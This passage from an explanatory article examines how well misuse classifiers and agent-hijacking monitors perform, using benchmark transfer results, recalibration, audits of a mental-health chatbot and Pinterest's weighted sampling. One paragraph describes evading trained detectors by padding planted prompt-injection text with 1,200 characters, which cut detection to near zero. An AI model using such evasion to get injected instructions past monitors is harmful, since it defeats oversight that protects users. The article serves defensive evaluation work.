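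The logistic regression's precision varied threefold, from 0.039 to 0.117, as mentioned in the first section, depending on the benign sessions in the test. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Its detection rate did not change, because the detector, its threshold and the attacks were the same throughout.

The researchers then trained detectors on four of the benchmark's five domains and tested them on the fifth. One detector, which reads the text of every step, had flagged 0.1% of benign sessions and 79.6% of attacks when trained on all five. In the held-out medical, coding and web domains, its false-alarm rate rose to 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6%. In banking and email, it failed mainly by missing attacks, catching only 34.5% and 62.0% of them. The detector still ranked attacks above benign sessions fairly well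 in all five domains, so the drop in performance came mostly from a threshold that no longer fitted the scores.

The contrast was sharper on another benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of agents with different tools and tasks. Besides the trained detectors, the researchers tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. They did not train it on either benchmark.

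| Detector | Benign flagged, AgentDrift | Benign flagged, AgentDojo | Attacks flagged, AgentDrift | Attacks flagged, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on AgentDrift | 19.2% | 22.4% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| AlignmentCheck using Llama 3.3 | 22.1% | 17.3% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| AlignmentCheck using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 3.8% | 87.4% | 88.3% |

The logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose by three points, which would not worry most companies, but its detection rate fell to the same level as its false-alarm rate. This made it useless, since the sessions it flagged were no more likely to be misuse than sessions picked at random. For AlignmentCheck with Claude, the false-alarm rate fell by a factor of eight while the detection rate barely changed. A change in either rate is therefore not a reliable guide to a change in the other.

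Attackers can also lower the detection rate themselves. The trained detectors relied partly on the length of the text that tools return, which anyone planting instructions in that text can control. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and the recurrent network's from 68.2% to zero. The benign sessions did not change, so every false-alarm rate stayed the same. The researchers did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent, but nothing about them suggests that padding would be a serious obstacle.

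### Recalibrating on new benign traffic

Resetting the threshold on benign data from the new setting can restore the false-alarm rate if there is enough data. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent benign cases, even if the analyst sets the threshold at the highest benign score. Gao had only 23 benign cases for one benchmark, too few to support a limit of 5% or even 10%, and therefore set no threshold. Without a threshold, a monitor flags nothing, so it raises no false alarms and detects no misuse.

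Even with enough cases, the new data must resemble the traffic. Gao monitored agents on AgentDojo for hijacking, using 100 benign calibration cases to set thresholds that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 10%. On 75 benign test cases with different user tasks, the rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. If the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. At a stricter setting, the monitor that reads internal states raised no false alarms but caught 2 of 38 attacks.

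Companies often have no labels for new traffic, so Abbasi and colleagues also tried recalibrating without them. They took 200 unlabelled sessions from a held-out domain and set the threshold to produce the same share of alerts as before. This lowered the logistic regression's false-alarm rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when attacks made up 2% of sessions, the recurrent network caught only 12–27% of the attacks. At that prevalence nearly all alerts are false alarms, so matching the share of alerts constrains the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate.

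This kind of failure can happen even when every benign label is correct. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of planted instructions with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on one source of benign text. Even with the most favourable source, the detectors missed 69% to 97% of attacks hidden in documents. The study then reset the threshold using benign documents from the target itself. One detector scored many of those documents so high that only a threshold at the top of its scale kept false alarms to 1%. At that threshold, it missed 98.3% of attacks in one set of documents and 99.3% in another.

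## Audits of unflagged traffic: a mental-health chatbot and Pinterest

A company can measure its classifier's misses directly in the target traffic instead of applying a rate from another dataset. It draws a random sample of the requests the classifier did not flag, has people label them, and counts the harmful ones. This is expensive because nearly everything the reviewers read will be harmless.

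### 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* audits Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, Ash. Most of the paper's authors work for Slingshot. The chatbot should respond to signs of suicide risk or self-harm with crisis resources such as a helpline number. A separate classifier also reads users' messages and shows a banner with such resources when it detects a risk. Unlike many people who misuse a model, the people in danger whom this classifier looks for usually have no reason to evade it, but the same statistics apply to counting its misses.

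The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model judged each one four times, and psychologists reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged and the classifier had not. In September, a single flag was enough for a review. This produced more conversations than the psychologists could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags in December.

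| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |

The classifier therefore missed at least 80 conversations with a real risk. Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of them. A classifier can also miss someone who is not trying to hide. In one transcript, the user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash interpreted it correctly but the classifier did not flag it.

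The share of risky conversations that the classifier missed is harder to estimate. If all 456 that it detected were actually risky, the share would be 80 / 536, or 15%. But nobody reviewed those 456, and the psychologists found no risk in more than three quarters of the conversations they did review.

Clinicians who could not see either system's verdict read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations and found a risk in six, or 1%. That suggests about 200 risky conversations in all, of which 80 misses would be 40%. The 95% interval for six in 600 runs from 0.37% to about 2.2%, so there may have been as many as 430 risky conversations, of which 80 would be 19%. Even 430 is fewer than the 456 detections, so some of those were probably false alarms, and the classifier's miss rate was probably above 15%.

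### Two denominators

Ash gave crisis resources in all six risky conversations in the random sample, so the clinicians found no failure of the whole system. The study uses the rule of three to put an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on what it calls the false-negative rate.

That figure is a share of all conversations, whereas a miss rate is a share of the risky ones, and the sample contained only six of those. With no failures among those six, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on the miss rate.

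The two kinds of bound are easy to convert. If detected cases make up a share d of all traffic and missed cases a share m, then

miss rate = m / (m + d)

With d at 1% and m at most 0.5%, the miss rate could be as high as 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. This is close to the 39% from the direct calculation, and both are far above 0.5%.

The larger audit is more informative about the whole system. It found three conversations, all involving self-harm, in which the user got no crisis resources. The study reports a failure rate of 0.38%, which is these three failures divided by the 800 conversations the judge flagged. They are also 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and about 1.5% of the estimated 200 risky ones. The 1.5% is the closest to a miss rate, but it assumes the judge overlooked no failures. The judge flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, but with so few cases, the 95% interval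 for its detection rate extends down to 54%.

### The cost when misuse is rare

A risk that appears in 1% of conversations is common compared with most misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly. At a rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 600 messages would have a 74% chance of containing none.

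Suppose a company wants to show that its classifier misses no more than one request in 100,000. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 300,000 requests and find no misses. At one minute per request, that would take 5,000 hours. A classifier that missed one request in 200,000 would meet the target but probably fail this test, because reviewers would find 1.5 misses on average and have only a 22% chance of finding none.

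Even 300,000 clean reviews may say little about the miss rate. If the classifier correctly flags one request in 100,000, a bound of one miss in 100,000 allows a miss rate of 50%. To bound the miss rate at R, the company needs m to be at most dR / (1 − R), which takes about

n = 3(1 − R) / (dR)

clean reviews. For R = 10% and the same number of correct flags, n is 2.7 million.

### Sampling more heavily where the score is high

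Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on requests that look suspicious. Pinterest has run a system of this kind daily for over a year to estimate the share of views on the platform that go to content breaking a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

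Each day, the system samples from the content that people saw, favouring items with many views and items that a safety model considers risky. An item with C views and a risk score of s gets the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The company chooses ν and γ to set how strongly views and risk count. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero even if the safety model sees no risk. On each draw, the probability of picking item j is its share of the total weight:

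p_j = w_j / Σ w

A sample drawn this way contains far more violations than the platform does. To correct for this, the analyst divides each result by the probability of drawing that item, which is called inverse-probability weighting. Take the simpler task of counting harmful items. Let y_j be 1 if item j is harmful and 0 if it is not, so that the total is M = Σ y_j. For a single draw, the expected value of y / p is

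E[y / p] = Σ p_j × (y_j / p_j) = Σ y_j = M

The probabilities cancel. Averaging over n draws gives an estimate with the same expected value but less noise:

estimate of M = (1/n) × Σ (y_i / p_i)

where the sum now runs over the items drawn. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943. Pinterest uses it to estimate the number of views of violating content and the number of all views, then divides the first by the second.

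The cancellation does not depend on the quality of the safety model. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The variance is

(1/n) × (Σ y_j / p_j − M²)

so a harmful item with a tiny p_j adds a great deal to it. If p_j is zero, the item can never enter the sample and the estimate leaves it out. This is the overlap condition again.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which deals with safety models for drug discovery, lists two further conditions for this kind of weighting. The analyst must know the selection probabilities or be able to estimate them, and selection must be unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the known features. An audit meets both conditions because the company sets the probabilities itself, while user reports meet neither because nobody knows how likely a given victim is to complain. At Pinterest, the estimated prevalence was only weakly correlated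 with confirmed user reports.

For the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar gain. With 100 labels, sampling in proportion to the square root of the score was about 12.6 times as efficient as random sampling, while stratified sampling was no better than random sampling.

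Pinterest labels roughly 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. It can reliably detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next in prevalence, the share of views that go to violations. It doesn't publish absolute figures, and prevalence is not a miss rate. But an AI company could use the same method to estimate how many of its unflagged requests are harmful, then compare that number with its number of correct flags.

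### Harmful requests with low scores

In this invented example, a company has a million unflagged requests. It reviews 1,000 that scored just below the threshold and 1,000 that scored far below it:

| | Near the threshold | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged requests | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each review | 10 | 990 |
| Harmful requests found | 20 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 200 | 0 |

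The estimate is 200 missed harmful requests. Near the threshold, the 95% interval is about 130 to 307. In the low-score group, reviewers found no harmful requests among the 1,000 they checked, which gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or 2,970 requests. If they had found one there, the overall estimate would have risen from 200 to 1,190.

Suppose that the classifier also flagged 800 harmful requests correctly, as in the first section's example. Its miss rate is 20% if it missed 200 harmful requests and 80% if it missed 3,170. The 800 correct flags alone were compatible with about the same range of miss rates.

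The usual variance formula would hide this. All 1,000 low-score results are the same, so the formula assigns that group no uncertainty and gives a 95% interval of about 113 to 287 total misses. An analyst should calculate the bound for the low-score group separately.

Oversampling near the threshold raises the upper bound on total misses. If the company had reviewed 2,000 requests at random and found nothing harmful, the upper bound would have been 1,500 misses. But if there were 200 misses, a random sample of that size would have a 67% chance of containing none, which would leave the company with no examples to study. Reviewing near the threshold is a good way to find misses and monitor changes in their number, but a low bound on the total requires many reviews of low-score requests. To bring the low-score group's bound down to 200, the company would need to review 14,850 of that group's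 requests and find nothing harmful.

How much this matters depends on how often harmful requests get very low scores. Dobi and colleagues tested their method under favourable conditions, using simulated data in which violations tended to score high. On a scale from 0 to 1, fewer than one violation in 5,000 would score below 0.2, the average for harmless items. A classifier that misses disguised attacks may give many of them scores as low as those of ordinary requests.

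### Errors in the labels

So far the reviewers have made no mistakes. Suppose they recognise only a share r of the harmful requests they read. Each review then finds a miss with probability mr instead of m, so n clean reviews give the bound

m ≤ 3 / (nr)

With r at 60%, 300,000 clean reviews would show only that the classifier misses at most one request in 60,000.

Careful reviewers overlook defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

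Companies increasingly use language models for labelling because they are cheaper. Pinterest says that this cut its costs by more than a factor of ten, at a quality close to that of its human reviewers. But a language model also labels some harmless items as harmful. If it does so with probability f, the analyst can correct for both kinds of error with the formula from Sophos's medical example:

m = (labelled share − f) / (r − f)

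Here the labelled share is the share of items that the model labels harmful. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The correction works well when harm is common but becomes unreliable when harm is much rarer than labelling errors. Suppose that 200 of a million unflagged requests are harmful, that r is 95% and that f is 1%. The model labels 190 harmful requests and 9,998 harmless ones as harmful. With the exact values of r and f, the correction gives the true figure of 200 misses. If the analyst instead believes that f is 0.95%, it gives 732, and if the analyst believes that f is 1.05%, it gives about −330. To measure f with a standard error of even 0.01 percentage points, the company would need about 990,000 requests known to be harmless.

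*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance arose because the test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If two had, the estimated prevalence would have been negative.

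Correcting for false alarms can produce negative estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four rates for a film catalogue using a false-alarm rate based on three labels, and three of the results were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero when the labelled share is below f, which was 3.2% in that paper. If missed misuse were 0.02% of traffic, that rule would produce a zero about half the time. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that r and f are also estimates, so an interval that ignores their uncertainty is too narrow. Many analysts still treat both as known.

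The correction also cannot help if the labeller finds nothing, because the estimate then cannot be above zero, whatever r is. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied raised no flags, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The mental-health audit took a better approach by having people check what the language model labelled as harmful. In the invented example, reviewers would read 10,188 requests instead of a million and confirm 190 of the 200 misses. The labelling model's false alarms would then add to the reviewers' work but not bias the result. The company still has to know r, and it should measure r on harmful requests that the classifier missed, because those are probably harder for the labelling model to detect than the ones the classifier caught. Taking r from a standard test set would bring back the transfer assumption that the audit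 was meant to avoid.

### Traffic that nobody may read

An audit also requires permission to read people's requests. The Ash audit used only conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The researchers note that these users may differ from other users in distress, trust or engagement.

Business customers often insist on more privacy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, for eligible customers, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing them, and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models and considers this essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic has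 also announced an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

A request that nobody may read has no chance of entering the sample, and weighting the sample cannot correct for that. Suppose 30% of a company's traffic is off limits and an audit of the other 70% finds a miss rate of 20%. Applying that rate to all traffic assumes that misuse looks the same in both parts, but people who want to misuse a model have an obvious reason to prefer the part that nobody reads.

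### Estimating errors without labels

A program that could estimate a classifier's errors without labels would avoid much of this cost, and could run on traffic that people are not allowed to read. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) propose one in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. It trains two probes on the internal state of a safety classifier, using examples labelled according to the company's own policy. One probe estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts.

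Adding up the error probabilities e_j for all the requests that the classifier passed gives an estimate of its misses:

estimated misses = Σ e_j

This holds if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 3% of the verdicts with an estimated 3% chance of error are wrong. Sandoval and Topcu prove the result for probes calibrated to current traffic and state that it does not hold when traffic drifts. Using the probes therefore requires the same kind of transfer assumption as using the classifier.

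Ordinary calibration errors are also large compared with the rate of misuse when misuse is rare. On test data similar to the training data, the probes' average calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, small enough for the probes to be useful there because unsafe content was common. If only 0.02% of passed requests are harmful, an error of 1.1 points in the average would be 55 times the rate the company wants to estimate.

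The method did better at correcting individual verdicts. Across three classifiers and two datasets, reversing the verdicts that were probably wrong caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had passed. The false-alarm rate changed by between -5.3 and +7.0 points.

The researchers also used the probes to detect changes in traffic. They simulated attack campaigns by gradually adding a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs with a campaign and in 14 of 90 runs without one. But by the time of the first alarm, attacks typically made up 11.5% of traffic, far more than most companies would ever see. In a separate test with one campaign after another, the monitor raised no alarm for two of the later campaigns. After an alarm, the company still has to label new traffic and retrain the probes, which took a median of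 600 labels per campaign.

The probes therefore can't replace an audit, but they could make one more efficient. A company could use their error estimates as the risk score in a system like Pinterest's, where a bad estimate adds noise without biasing the result. In the experiments, probes that used the classifier's internal state caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of the missed items than probes that used only its score, so they might pick out some of the harmful requests among the 990,000 with low scores. Requests that the probes also rate as low-risk would have a small chance of selection, and the company would still need thousands of reviews to put an upper bound on how many of them are harmful.
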